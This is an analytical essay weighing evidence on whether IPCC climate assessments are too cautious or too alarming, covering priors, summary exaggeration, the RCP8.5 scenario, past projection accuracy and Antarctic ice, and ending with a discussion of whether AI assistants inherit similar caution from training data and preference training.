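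Suppose that claims of a certain surprising kind are true 1% of the time, and that a new piece of evidence is ten times likelier to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability that the claim is true is then

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.1 / 1.09 ≈ 9%.

Out of 1,000 such claims, 10 are true and 990 are false. If the evidence turns up for half of the true claims and one in twenty of the false ones, it turns up for 5 true claims and about 50 false ones, so only 5 of the roughly 55 claims with evidence are true.

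A panel that looks at this evidence and writes "very unlikely" has used the IPCC's scale properly, since the term covers anything up to 10%. About one such claim in eleven will still turn out to be true, and panels will seem too timid to a historian who collects only those cases. If a second, independent result of the same strength arrives, the probability rises to 50%, and a third raises it to 91%. A panel that rejects the first paper and accepts the claim after the third will look slow even though it made no mistake. Schmidt concedes that assessments lag the literature by a few years but thinks they are usually more robust as a result.

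This justifies a panel in disbelieving an alarming claim, but not in leaving it out of its report. If missing the danger would do twenty times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold for a warning is 1/21, or just under 5%, and a claim with a 9% chance of being true is well above it. The report should then give the 9% and explain what is at stake.

The defence also depends on where the 1% came from. Doubt about the methane release rests on an estimate of how much methane there is and on two warm periods in which no such release occurred. By contrast, "stefan" described a habit of people who have lived all their lives in a stable world and find it hard to believe that it could become very different. Their experience comes from a climate that human emissions had changed much less, so it is weak evidence about a much warmer one. If the evidence justified a starting probability of 10%, the same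 new finding would raise it to 53%, but a panel that started at 1% out of habit would report 9%.

Schmidt's example of a real surprise is the Antarctic ozone hole. Chemists knew the relevant reactions in theory but left them out of their predictions because they did not think them important. They had not considered the possibility of a hole, which can feel the same to a forecaster as having found it improbable.

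A panel can also start from a sound estimate of 1% and go wrong later. For example, three new papers might each be strong enough to raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 9%. If the panel compares each paper with the original 1%, it will reject all three, although together they make the claim 91% likely. That figure assumes the papers are independent, and three that use the same ice-sheet model may provide little more evidence than one. The panel also has to hold surprising good news to the same standard. The critics of the cooling forecast did so, but one case is too few to tell whether panels generally do.

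### Whether the summaries exaggerate

Schmidt's reply and the argument from priors both defend assessments against the charge of timidity. More recent evidence suggests that the most widely read parts of the assessments lean towards alarm. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examined how lead authors and governments condense the IPCC's Technical Summary into the Summary for Policymakers, and how newspapers report on that Summary. The researchers matched claims in each shorter text with claims in its source, which gave them about 114,000 pairs from all six assessments between 1990 and 2023 and ten major American and British outlets. They used language models to score the pairs.

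At both points the claims moved towards the severe end of the source, but stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. For the invented coast, the Technical Summary would give a rise of 0.4 to 0.9 metres and the Summary for Policymakers would give "up to 0.9 metres". Most of the shift came from emphasising the severe end of a range in this way, less from dropping the words for uncertainty, and almost none from selecting the worst-case emissions scenarios. Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers showed similar patterns.

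In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised the use of extreme scenarios in climate research, reports the sizes of these effects. The models scored each pair on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, and Pielke reports the average as a percentage of the largest possible upward shift. The shift from the Technical Summary to the Summary for Policymakers was +4% to +13%, depending on the assessment, and media coverage added another +5% to +9%. He notes that the data files are not yet available and calls the findings preliminary.

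On a scale that ends at 2, a 13% shift is an average of 0.26 points, as if about one claim in four had moved up one step and the rest had not moved. A 4% shift would be about one claim in twelve. These changes are modest, and some may be improvements. The scores measure how far a text departs from its source, and whether a departure is a fault depends on what the reader needs. A summary for people who must prepare for the worst, such as the designer of a flood barrier, might reasonably score above zero.

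The comparison uses only the approved Summary, so it also can't show whether the authors or the government delegates caused the shift at the first point. Separating the two would require scoring the draft that went into the approval session as well.

### What the scoring models might add

A language model that scores severity may add its own bias. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models rated the severity of Chinese news headlines on a five-point scale. When the researchers rewrote neutral headlines with emotional wording and an approximate quantity, the ratings rose by 0.65 to 0.88 points. Showing the models the article as well reduced the bias by 54% to 80%, but it remained in all four. Those reductions would leave a bias of about 0.16 points for DeepSeek and about 0.35 for MiMo.

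If the models in the climate study reacted to wording in the same way, their scores could show exaggeration where the numbers had not changed. A remaining bias of 0.16 to 0.35 points is about as large as the whole shift that Pielke reports, though the comparison is rough because the headline experiment used other models and another task. Journalists use vivid language and the IPCC mostly doesn't, so this bias should inflate the newspaper result more than the result for the Summary for Policymakers.

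Pielke reports that the scores from all three models in the study (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) shifted in the same direction, though Gemini's were consistently lower. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one company's model produced the result. It is weaker evidence against a bias that all three share, since developers train such models on much the same kinds of text. A stricter check would be to have climate scientists rate a sample of the statements without knowing which document each came from. *ClimateX* (2023) made a similar comparison with human judgements for confidence levels, testing how accurately language models could assess the levels that experts had assigned to sentences from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment.

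Pielke is more hopeful about the models as judges. He compares them to a camera system that Major League Baseball installed to check its umpires. A study of 3.5 million pitches had found that umpires slightly favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, and he writes that the bias disappeared where the cameras were in use. But a language model is a less independent judge than a camera that records where the ball went, because it learned what counts as severe from text people wrote, including newspapers.

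Other evidence about the press is mixed. An essay in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2018 *Guardian* headline about having 12 years to limit "climate change catastrophe". In the IPCC report behind it, 2030 was the approximate deadline for holding warming to 1.5°C, a political target rather than the point where catastrophe begins. But James Painter of Oxford's Reuters Institute and his co-authors found very few stories of the "only 12 years to act" type in news coverage of the IPCC's scenarios. This finding is compatible with the Galiani result, because newspapers could favour the upper ends of ranges without printing such stories.

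Severe numbers may not alarm readers. Gilliver (2025) reports on a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, in which some of the IPCC's wording made people think scientists were "divided" and the predictions "extreme or implausible".

### Whether this refutes the least-drama thesis

Pielke writes that the new study "comprehensively refutes" the idea that climate scientists purposely underplay their findings, and he names Brysse and Hansen as the people it contradicts. But Brysse and colleagues attributed the underplaying to ordinary scientific values and did not claim it was deliberate.

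The larger problem is that the two sides measured different things. Galiani and colleagues compared a summary with its source. Brysse and colleagues compared the IPCC's projections with what later happened, and examined how its authors had treated the available evidence. Suppose the papers on the invented coast support a rise of 0.4 to 0.9 metres, but cautious chapter authors print 0.3 to 0.7. The Summary for Policymakers then warns of "up to 0.7 metres", and neither text mentions the one-in-twenty chance of more than 1.5 metres. A model comparing the Summary with the chapter would record a shift towards severity, even though the Summary's warning was still too mild.

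A summary can emphasize the top of a range even when that top is too low, and this may have happened in 2007. By Pielke's account, the shift between the Technical Summary and the Summary for Policymakers was largest in that year's assessment. Brysse and colleagues thought the same assessment's sea-level range was too cautious.

Pielke counts seven stages between the choice of emissions scenarios and the newspaper story, and says that the study covers two of the transitions between them. He concludes that its figures are a minimum and that the full exaggeration is probably larger. That would follow only if the other stages were biased in the same direction or unbiased. This is disputed, because the least-drama thesis is mainly about how chapter authors judge the literature.

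The study weakens one part of the case for timidity, Hansen's view that the IPCC is reticent because it needs governments' agreement. If governments generally diluted the science, the Summary for Policymakers should come out milder than the Technical Summary, but in all six assessments it came out more severe. The result also counts against the view that scientists avoid drama whenever they write, since lead authors draft the Summary. If human raters confirm the scores, defenders of the thesis will have to look for the bias earlier in the process, in what the chapters include and how wide their ranges are.

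### The dispute over the highest emissions scenario

In May 2026 US President Donald Trump said on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. He was referring to the scenario RCP8.5, whose updated version is SSP5-8.5. If he were right, this would be the clearest case of an assessment leaning towards alarm.

To make a climate projection, researchers first assume a path for future emissions, which depends on things like population, energy prices and policy. They then use climate models to calculate how the planet would respond. SSP5-8.5 is one of the assumed emissions paths. The 8.5 stands for the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the Earth would be taking in by 2100.

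McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *Factcheck*, explain that the IPCC neither designed the RCP8.5 scenario nor declared it wrong. Scientists developed it in the early 2010s to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous ten years and coal use by nearly 50%, so continued rapid growth seemed realistic. Some research papers then described the scenario as "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without further action. Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on scenarios, told Carbon Brief that this was incorrect and that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". Two critics had argued in 2017 that the fivefold increase in coal use it required was "exceptionally unlikely".

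The dispute began in April 2026 with *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, in which Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the climate models that will inform the IPCC's next assessment. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also wrote that many of the lowest old pathways no longer fit what has happened in the 2020s. They call plausibility a subjective judgement, assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and accept that the future may fall outside the range the scenarios cover.

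Defenders of RCP8.5, the old scenario, say that it was possible in 2011 and that progress has since ruled it out, while critics say that it was never realistic. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster think that each side is partly right and try to estimate how much of the drop in projected warming each explains. They calculate about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under the new scenario that continues current policies, some 1.7°C below RCP8.5. The older no-policy scenarios averaged about 3.5°C. On that basis, progress accounts for 0.7°C of the difference, and the remaining 1.0°C reflects how extreme RCP8.5 was to begin with. They stress that nobody can know where the world would have gone without that progress.

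This supports part of Pielke's complaint. A study that presented RCP8.5 as the expected future overstated the expected warming by about a degree, even by the standards of its time. He also reasonably objects to the finding that worst-case scenarios contributed almost nothing to the shift in the summaries. The Sixth Assessment's sea-level range for 2100, 0.28 to 1.01 metres, spans several scenarios, so a writer who quotes the top of it has in effect chosen the highest emissions, even if the scoring counts this as an emphasis on magnitude.

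Retiring the scenario does not show, however, whether scientists have judged the climate's response correctly. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. SSP5-8.5 produced 4.7°C of warming by 2100 and the new High scenario 3.3°C. Only the emissions differed, so the 1.4°C drop comes entirely from changed assumptions about human behaviour. Within the High scenario, where emissions are fixed, the 5–95% range is 2.6°C to 4.4°C. Uncertainty about the climate's response therefore spans 1.8°C, more than the difference between the two scenarios.

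Earlier projections may even have understated that uncertainty. According to Van Vuuren and colleagues, previous scenario experiments prescribed the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, so the results left out the uncertainty about how much of the emitted gas the land and oceans would absorb as the world warmed. Most of the new runs will start from emissions and have each model calculate the concentration, which the researchers expect to widen the range of results. An earlier projection could therefore have assumed emissions that were too high and still given too narrow a range of outcomes.

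A lower emissions path also does not rule out the temperatures that made the old scenario frightening. Hausfather estimates that, under current policies, the chance of reaching 4°C is about 3% by 2100 and about 25% by 2150 if emissions continue.

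## What the record of past climate projections shows

The IPCC has published climate projections since 1990, and we can now compare the older ones with measurements. Its central estimates of sea-level rise were too low for years but have recently been accurate, while its first estimate of warming was too high. Until 2012, Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than the models projected, but it has shrunk little since.

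### Sea level

Rahmstorf, Cazenave, Hansen and colleagues (2007), in *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections*, compared the IPCC's 2001 report with measurements made since 1990, when its projections begin. Satellites showed sea level rising by 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate for those years was less than 2 mm a year. The observed rise followed the upper limit of the IPCC's projected range, which allowed for uncertainty about land ice.

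They warned that the period was short and that natural swings lasting a decade could explain much of the gap. But the gap persisted. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) put the measured rise at 3.2 mm a year, 60% faster than the projected 2.0 mm. It also reported that over a much longer period, 1961 to 2003, the models gave 1.2 mm a year and the measurements 1.8 mm, which makes a temporary fluctuation an unlikely explanation.

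The 2007 report did no better, because its projections started from nearly the same low rate, well below the satellite measurement. Its middle estimates average 34 cm for the 21st century. Although the models projected an acceleration, that is about how much the sea would rise if it continued at the satellite rate without speeding up. Only the models at the top of the IPCC's range matched the recent measurements, and those projected 37 to 60 cm. Rahmstorf and colleagues acknowledge that even these models may have matched because they exaggerated past warming, which would also raise their sea level estimates.

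The IPCC's older sea-level projections, from 1996, were more accurate. Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and their colleagues compared them with three decades of satellite data. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC had projected a most likely rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by 9 cm. That is about 2.6 mm a year projected against 3.0 measured. On these figures, the IPCC's central estimate became less accurate between 1996 and 2001, although part of the difference may come from the periods compared, since an accelerating projection has its lowest rates in the early years.

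The IPCC's 2013 projections of sea level rise were well above those of 2007, as RealClimate noted at the time. In *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, Wang, Church and colleagues (2021) compared the 2013 projections with satellite records for 2007 to 2018. After removing the effects of El Niño and a slower Pacific cycle, they found a rise of 3.8 to 4.0 mm a year, depending on the record, which was almost identical to the projections for those years.

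The IPCC's projections were too low in 2001 and 2007 and were then corrected, which suggests that the panel lacked good models more than that it always shades its estimates down. But the test is limited, because the projections begin in 2007 and about half of the twelve years had already passed when the IPCC published them. Twelve years is also too short a period to measure how fast the rise is accelerating. An extra acceleration of 0.03 mm per year each year would put the sea only 2 mm above the projection after twelve years, but nearly 10 cm above it after eighty. Wang and colleagues used satellite data going back to 1993 to estimate the acceleration, and still could not tell the low, middle and high emissions scenarios apart.

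*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) gives the latest rates of sea level rise as 3.84 mm a year for 2018 to 2025, with a range of 3.01 to 4.67, and 3.67 mm a year for 2006 to 2025. Single years are almost useless for estimating the rate. Between 2024 and 2025 the sea rose by only 0.4 mm, because the change from El Niño to a weak La Niña altered where rain fell.

### How errors can cancel

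The 1996 report scores well partly because two of its errors partly offset each other. The IPCC underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, but its estimate of total sea-level rise was only about 1 cm too low. Its combined estimate for everything else, such as glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater, must therefore have been about 1 cm too high.

It helps here to use signed errors, which keep their direction, so that understating and overstating do not look alike. If we subtract the observation from the projection, a negative error means that the IPCC projected too little. The signed error of a total is the sum of the signed errors of its parts, in this case roughly

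−2 cm (ice sheets) + 1 cm (everything else) = −1 cm.

The errors may not keep offsetting each other. If the ice-sheet error grew to −8 cm over the following decades and the other error only to +2 cm, the total would be 6 cm too low, and no one could have predicted this from its earlier accuracy.

Carbon dioxide concentrations followed the IPCC's 2001 projections almost exactly, but Rahmstorf and colleagues call the match partly a coincidence. The IPCC had misjudged both industrial emissions and the amount of carbon that land and oceans would absorb, and the two errors offset each other.

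The 2013 report passes a stricter test. In *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*, Slangen, Palmer and colleagues compared its projections with observations for each contribution separately, again for 2007 to 2018. The measurements for Antarctica, Greenland and the expansion of seawater were all near the centre of the projected ranges. The measurement for glaciers was at the low end of its range, and the one for changes in water stored on land was at the high end. These differences still offset each other to some extent, but the close match in the total doesn't depend on a large hidden error in the ice-sheet projections.

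Breaking sea-level rise down by source also weakens the case that scientific reticence caused the early misses. Up to 2006 the ice sheets had added little to sea level. Most of the rise came from warmer water and from glaciers outside the polar regions, so these probably account for much of the shortfall in the 2001 projections. The shortfall for 1961 to 2003 is a clearer case, because that comparison used observed ice-sheet loss instead of modelled loss. Reticence is a poor explanation for errors in modelling the expansion of seawater. It fits the 1996 ice-sheet error better, although the plainer reason, in Tulane's account, is that little was known at the time about how warm ocean water could destabilise the Antarctic ice from below.

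Melting ice now contributes more to sea level rise than ocean warming does. ECO Magazine's *Record Greenhouse Gases, Sea Level, and Ocean Heat* gives average contributions since 2005 of 2.0 mm a year from melting ice sheets and glaciers and 1.6 mm from warming oceans. Errors in the other contributions will therefore be less likely to offset an error in projected ice loss.

Local errors can also cancel out in a global average, which matters to anyone building a sea wall. Perrette and Mengel (2025) observe in *Relative sea level projections constrained by historical trends at tide gauge sites* that existing local projections often do not match past measurements, even though the global average now does.

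### Temperature

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC projected that under business-as-usual emissions the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. From 1990 to 2011 it warmed by 0.16°C per decade, or 0.18°C after Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave removed the influence of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Both figures are below the bottom of the range. How much of this gap was an error about the climate depends on whether greenhouse gases increased as fast as the scenario assumed. Forster puts the current rate of human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade, which is close to the 1990 figure, but the projection was still too high for the first two decades.

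Individual scientists erred in both directions before the IPCC existed. In 1975 Wallace Broecker predicted 0.68°C of warming between 1980 and 2010. The observed warming was 0.48°C, and he overestimated it mostly because he ignored the time the oceans take to warm up. Hansen, who later accused his field of reticence, included that delay in a 1981 projection with his colleagues. They projected 0.28 to 0.45°C, so the top of their range was just below the observed warming.

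How well the IPCC's 2001 temperature projections match observed warming has depended on when they were checked. Rahmstorf and colleagues first found that the world had warmed by 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range, and listed natural variability as the first candidate explanation. After four cooler years, the Potsdam Institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)* put the trend at 0.17 to 0.19°C per decade, near the centre of the projections. Anyone who concluded in 2007 that the IPCC underestimates warming would have had to retract that by 2011. Forster now describes the warming of the last few years as higher than expected, and that conclusion could change in the same way.

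| Report | Quantity and period | Projected | Observed | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Temperature, 1990–2011 | 0.3°C per decade | 0.16–0.18°C | +0.12 to +0.14°C |
| 1996 | Sea level, 30 years | almost 8 cm | 9 cm | about −1 cm |
| 2001 | Temperature, 1990–2010 | 0.15–0.20°C per decade | 0.17–0.19°C | about 0 |
| 2001 | Sea level, 1993–2011 | 2.0 mm a year | 3.2 mm | −1.2 mm a year |
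| 2013 | Sea level, 2007–2018 | almost the same as observed | 3.8–4.0 mm a year | about 0 |

If a general distaste for alarming numbers had shaped the central estimates, we would expect the temperature errors to be negative too, but the only large one is positive. The negative errors occur only in sea level, where the models were weakest, which favours Schmidt's explanation that scientists report what they can calculate. Five comparisons, three of them about the same ocean, are too few to establish which explanation is right.

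### Arctic summer ice

Arctic sea ice reaches its smallest extent each September. In 2007 it retreated far beyond what any of the 18 models used by the IPCC had projected, and in 2012 it did so again. Scientific American's *How the IPCC Underestimated Climate Change*, written shortly after the 2012 record, gives that year's minimum as 1.32 million square miles (about 3.4 million square kilometres). The IPCC had expected summer ice to last until at least 2050. The climate scientist Michael Mann told the magazine that it "no longer looks tenable" to treat 2007 as a random dip, and the article reported that scientists now predicted an ice-free Arctic "in years, not decades".

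That has not happened. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026) puts this year's minimum, on 12 September, at 4.6 million square kilometres, about a third more than in 2012. It ties with 2008, 2010 and 2025 as the tenth lowest since satellite measurements began in late 1978. "We've plateaued", said Walt Meier of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center, adding that the ice is still low compared with the earlier part of the record. NASA's scientists attribute the pause partly to increased cloud cover over the past decade, which kept sunlight off the ice. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches Annual Low* (2025) reports that Meier attributes the 2012 record low to a warming atmosphere combined with unusual weather.

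Arctic sea ice has not recovered during the pause, and the 20 lowest summer minimums all fall in the last 20 years. NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Shrinks to Its 2026 Minimum* (2026) also reports that the remaining ice is younger and thinner, and that the winter maximum in March 2026 statistically tied with 2025 for the lowest on record. Scientists still project that the Arctic could be essentially free of ice in at least one summer before mid-century.

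The models greatly underestimated the decline in Arctic sea ice up to 2012, but people who extended that decline in a straight line or a steepening curve predicted much faster loss than has occurred since. In 2012 it would have been fair to call the IPCC's projections a serious underestimate. In 2026 we would have to withhold part of that judgment, because weather caused some of the early loss and the models expected the ice to still be there in 2050, which is 24 years away.

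### Why small chances resist scoring

The probability a forecaster gives to an extreme outcome is harder to check than a central estimate, because a forecaster who gives a disaster a 5% chance expects it not to happen.

Suppose one panel puts the chance of a sea-level disaster this century at 5% and another puts it at 20%, and we begin with no preference between them. If the century passes without a disaster, the probability that the first panel was right rises from 50% only to

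0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

After a hundred years without the disaster, we would have learned almost nothing about which panel had judged the evidence better. If the disaster did occur, the probability that the first panel was right would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%, which is more informative but would come too late to be useful.

Many forecasts would help, but only if the disasters were independent. If each panel had given its same probability to each of twenty independent disasters, and none occurred, that outcome would have a probability of 36% on the first panel's figures and 1% on the second's, which would favour the first panel by about 31 to 1. Twenty forecasts about Antarctic ice would not meet this condition, because they would mostly succeed or fail together.

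### Antarctic ice cliffs

The dispute about rapid collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs is a clear example of this difficulty. Floating ice shelves at the edge of the continent hold back the glaciers behind them. If a shelf broke up, it could leave a tall cliff of ice standing in the water, and a cliff above a certain height might collapse under its own weight. This might expose a taller cliff, which would collapse in turn. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model with this process in which Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 if emissions remained high.

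The IPCC had been more restrained three years earlier. As Slangen and colleagues recount, its 2013 report gave a likely contribution of −2 to 18.5 cm from the flow of Antarctic ice by 2100. It added that if the parts of the ice sheet resting below sea level collapsed, total sea-level rise could exceed the likely range, though by no more than several tenths of a metre. The panel left out an available survey of specialists' own probability estimates because the specialists had not documented their reasoning, so nobody could trace the figures to physical evidence.

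In a 2019 special report, the IPCC left the 2016 ice-cliff results out of its main projections. The model had produced too much surface melting, which made the timing and size of the ice loss uncertain. That is a reason to lower the estimate as well as postpone it. But the report suggested that users with little tolerance for risk might use the specialists' estimates.

The 2021 report went further and published a separate set of "low confidence" projections, which combine the specialists' judgements with an improved version of the ice-cliff model. At very high emissions, their upper values for both Greenland and Antarctica are considerably larger than those of the main projections. The IPCC did not include them in its likely ranges, so people who read only those ranges miss them. Other readers may take "low confidence" to mean "improbable", although the IPCC's confidence terms do not indicate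 probability.

Later work has not settled the question. *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*, a September 2026 preprint by Nauels, Möller and colleagues, compared seven simplified sea-level models that differ in whether and how they include the low-confidence ice processes. Under a scenario often used to represent current policies, the models projected a rise of 2.08 metres on average by 2300, with a range of 0.97 to 11.00 metres. Antarctica was the largest source of uncertainty. The models agreed fairly well about ocean expansion and glaciers, but the researchers warn that this is largely because the models share formulas and calibration data.

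Critics can read this episode as the IPCC keeping a frightening possibility out of its headline range for years, and defenders can read it as the IPCC declining to rely on a model with a known fault. Tide gauge measurements can't settle the disagreement before the end of the century. We can already check whether readers were able to find the high-end sea-level outcomes in the reports, and the 2021 report is clearly better than the 2013 report in this respect.

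### Choosing cases because they went wrong

Scientific American's article on the IPCC lists eight subjects on which the panel "missed predictions". A list like this can't show a general bias, even if every entry is correct. If an unbiased panel publishes 100 central estimates, about 50 will turn out too low, which is enough to fill six such lists. A writer could use the other 50 to accuse the same panel of alarmism.

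The eight low estimates would be stronger evidence of bias if somebody had picked the subjects before knowing the results. If the estimates were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all eight being too low would be 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256.

Several entries also do not show a projection that failed. Global emissions in 2010 were 9.1 billion tons of carbon, within the range of 7.7 to 9.7 billion that the IPCC had published in 2001. For temperature, the article compares the IPCC's 2007 projection for 2100 with a higher one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and presents the second as "reality", although both are forecasts. The IPCC had made no projection about permafrost or tipping points that could fail, and its early reports did not cover ocean acidification because hardly anyone had studied it. Only the entries on Arctic ice, the ice sheets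 and sea level compare a projection with measurements that contradict it.

The panels' omissions could still be serious, but they need a different test, which is whether the literature of the time supported a statement. A list of omissions has to include the dangers that later proved unimportant.

The same caveat applies to the histories in Brysse and colleagues. Their account of the 2007 sea-level range shows how a cautious choice came about, but they picked it as a likely example of caution, so it can't show how often panels make such choices. Törnqvist's result has a similar problem because it concerns a single accurate projection from 1996, and one success or failure can't establish whether projections are generally accurate or too cautious.

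### What a fair scoring would need

The scorers would have to fix the list of projections first so that they don't choose cases by their outcome. They could, for instance, take every numerical projection from every Summary for Policymakers, provided the projection's target date has passed. They would also have to fix the periods and measurements in advance, so that nobody could choose to end the comparison in 2007 for temperature or 2012 for Arctic ice.

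Scorers would then need to rerun each projection with actual emissions. Otherwise they would count a wrong guess about coal use as an error about the climate, as may have happened with the 1990 report. For totals such as sea level, they should also score each component.

Researchers could check for bias by counting how many outcomes were worse than the published range and how many were milder. The IPCC's "likely" ranges should contain the outcome at least two-thirds of the time, so up to ten misses in 30 ranges would be unremarkable. If there were ten misses and the panel had no bias, about five would be worse than projected and five milder. If nine or ten were worse, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only about 1% of the time. In practice, the test would need more than 30 ranges, because warming, ice loss and sea level move together and so don't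 provide independent evidence.

Even if past projections clearly leaned in one direction, that would not show whether the authors had misread their evidence or the evidence itself had been misleading. To find out, reviewers would have to go back to the papers available at each cut-off date and work out what range they supported, without looking at later data. This is the only practical test for projections of unlikely extremes, because it doesn't require waiting for a disaster or for the year 2100. Reviewers could apply it to the IPCC's next report in the week it appears.

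## Why assistants might learn the same caution

The caution of climate panels, so far as it exists, comes from people with reputations to protect and from groups that have to agree. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has no career or co-authors, but it learned from what such groups wrote. It might repeat conclusions that were already too mild, or apply the hedged tone of expert prose to findings that nobody doubts. Even if it picked up neither habit from those texts, it might become cautious later in training if raters gave alarming answers lower scores. There is some evidence on each possibility, and a fair amount of it points away from caution.

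### Copying the conclusions

If a panel reports that the sea at a hypothetical coast will rise by 0.4 to 0.9 metres, thousands of web pages may repeat that range, while the one-in-twenty chance of more than 1.5 metres appears in only a few dozen papers. A language model will then learn the range much better than the chance of a larger rise.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) provides good evidence that models repeat published views. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers how probable it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, a question AI researchers had answered in a 2023 survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the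 middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models' figure is probably an echo of the training data, shaped by later training, rather than an independent judgement.

Whether the models understate the risk depends on the comparison, because their typical answer is twice the median researcher's but well below the researchers' mean. Their answers clearly vary less than the researchers' do. This could happen without any bias, since each model may be giving roughly the same average of many human answers, and such an average varies little however much people disagree. But a user who hears "about 10%" from five assistants may take this for five independent confirmations. The assistants' answers resemble the single position an expert panel presents, except that no meeting was held to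 reach it. The models are also becoming more alike. The standard deviation of their answers was 5.5 percentage points for those released before March 5, 2026 and 3.4 for those released later.

Kauk also asked for a 90% interval around each estimate. With more reasoning, the top of the interval was slightly higher, but the estimate itself hardly changed. Compared with medium reasoning effort, the top was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning.

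Copying can make assistants either more or less cautious, however. They learn from newspapers as well as from assessments, and Galiani and colleagues found that newspapers favour the severe end of the IPCC's ranges. A model trained on both might understate the severity of climate change, overstate it or get it about right.

### A simulated panel of cybersecurity experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's judgement of a danger with that of experts. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much more damage criminals would do in ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms if they had help from AI systems of various abilities. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. The researchers gave the same task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five invented experts.

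The model's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The total risk is a product of these factors, so moderate differences multiply. If the model's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half the humans', its total would be one-eighth of theirs. In the study, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the model's.

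The model's estimates also had a thinner tail, which by itself lowers the expected damage. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculate the mean from the lowest plausible value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest plausible value *b*:

*μ* = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

Suppose an attack most likely costs its victim $2 million but might cost anything from $1 million to $20 million. The mean is (1 + 8 + 20)/6, or about $4.8 million. An estimator who keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million gets a mean of $2 million. The researchers saw this happen in some of the scenarios that only the model assessed. They had supplied wide, lopsided ranges for attacks without AI, and the model often returned narrower, more symmetric ones for attacks with AI. In those cases, the calculated risk was lower with AI than without it.

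Murray and colleagues think the model's totals may be systematically too low. The human estimates may just as well be too high, since nobody knows the true values and the nine experts were those who chose to take part out of 43 invited. The model was also sometimes inconsistent, predicting less harm from a more capable AI system than from a weaker one. The comparison covers only one scenario and one model, and it doesn't show whether the low numbers came from the training texts or from preference training.

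### Copying the tone

An assistant might get the numbers right but still describe them too cautiously, because it was trained on a great deal of prose like the IPCC's, in which the strongest terms on the uncertainty scales are rare.

But tone is the easiest thing for later training to change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has only learned to predict text. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text typical of web pages, including mentions of his brother and of John McCain. A model that has also had preference training just gives the name. The book recommends thinking of preference training largely in terms of style.

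An assistant's tone may depend more on its raters than on the scientists it learned from. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reviews earlier research on how models express probabilities, including a finding that they prioritize decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and hedge little. Assistants would probably hedge more if they had simply inherited the style of scientific papers.

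### How preference training changes the odds

Developers usually train the assistant to earn a high reward, meaning the score that a second model predicts a rater would give, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes this as the dominant method. Let *π*₀(*y* | *x*) be the original probability of answering request *x* with *y*, let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward, and let *β* set the strength of the penalty. The trained probabilities that strike the best balance are

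*π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*).

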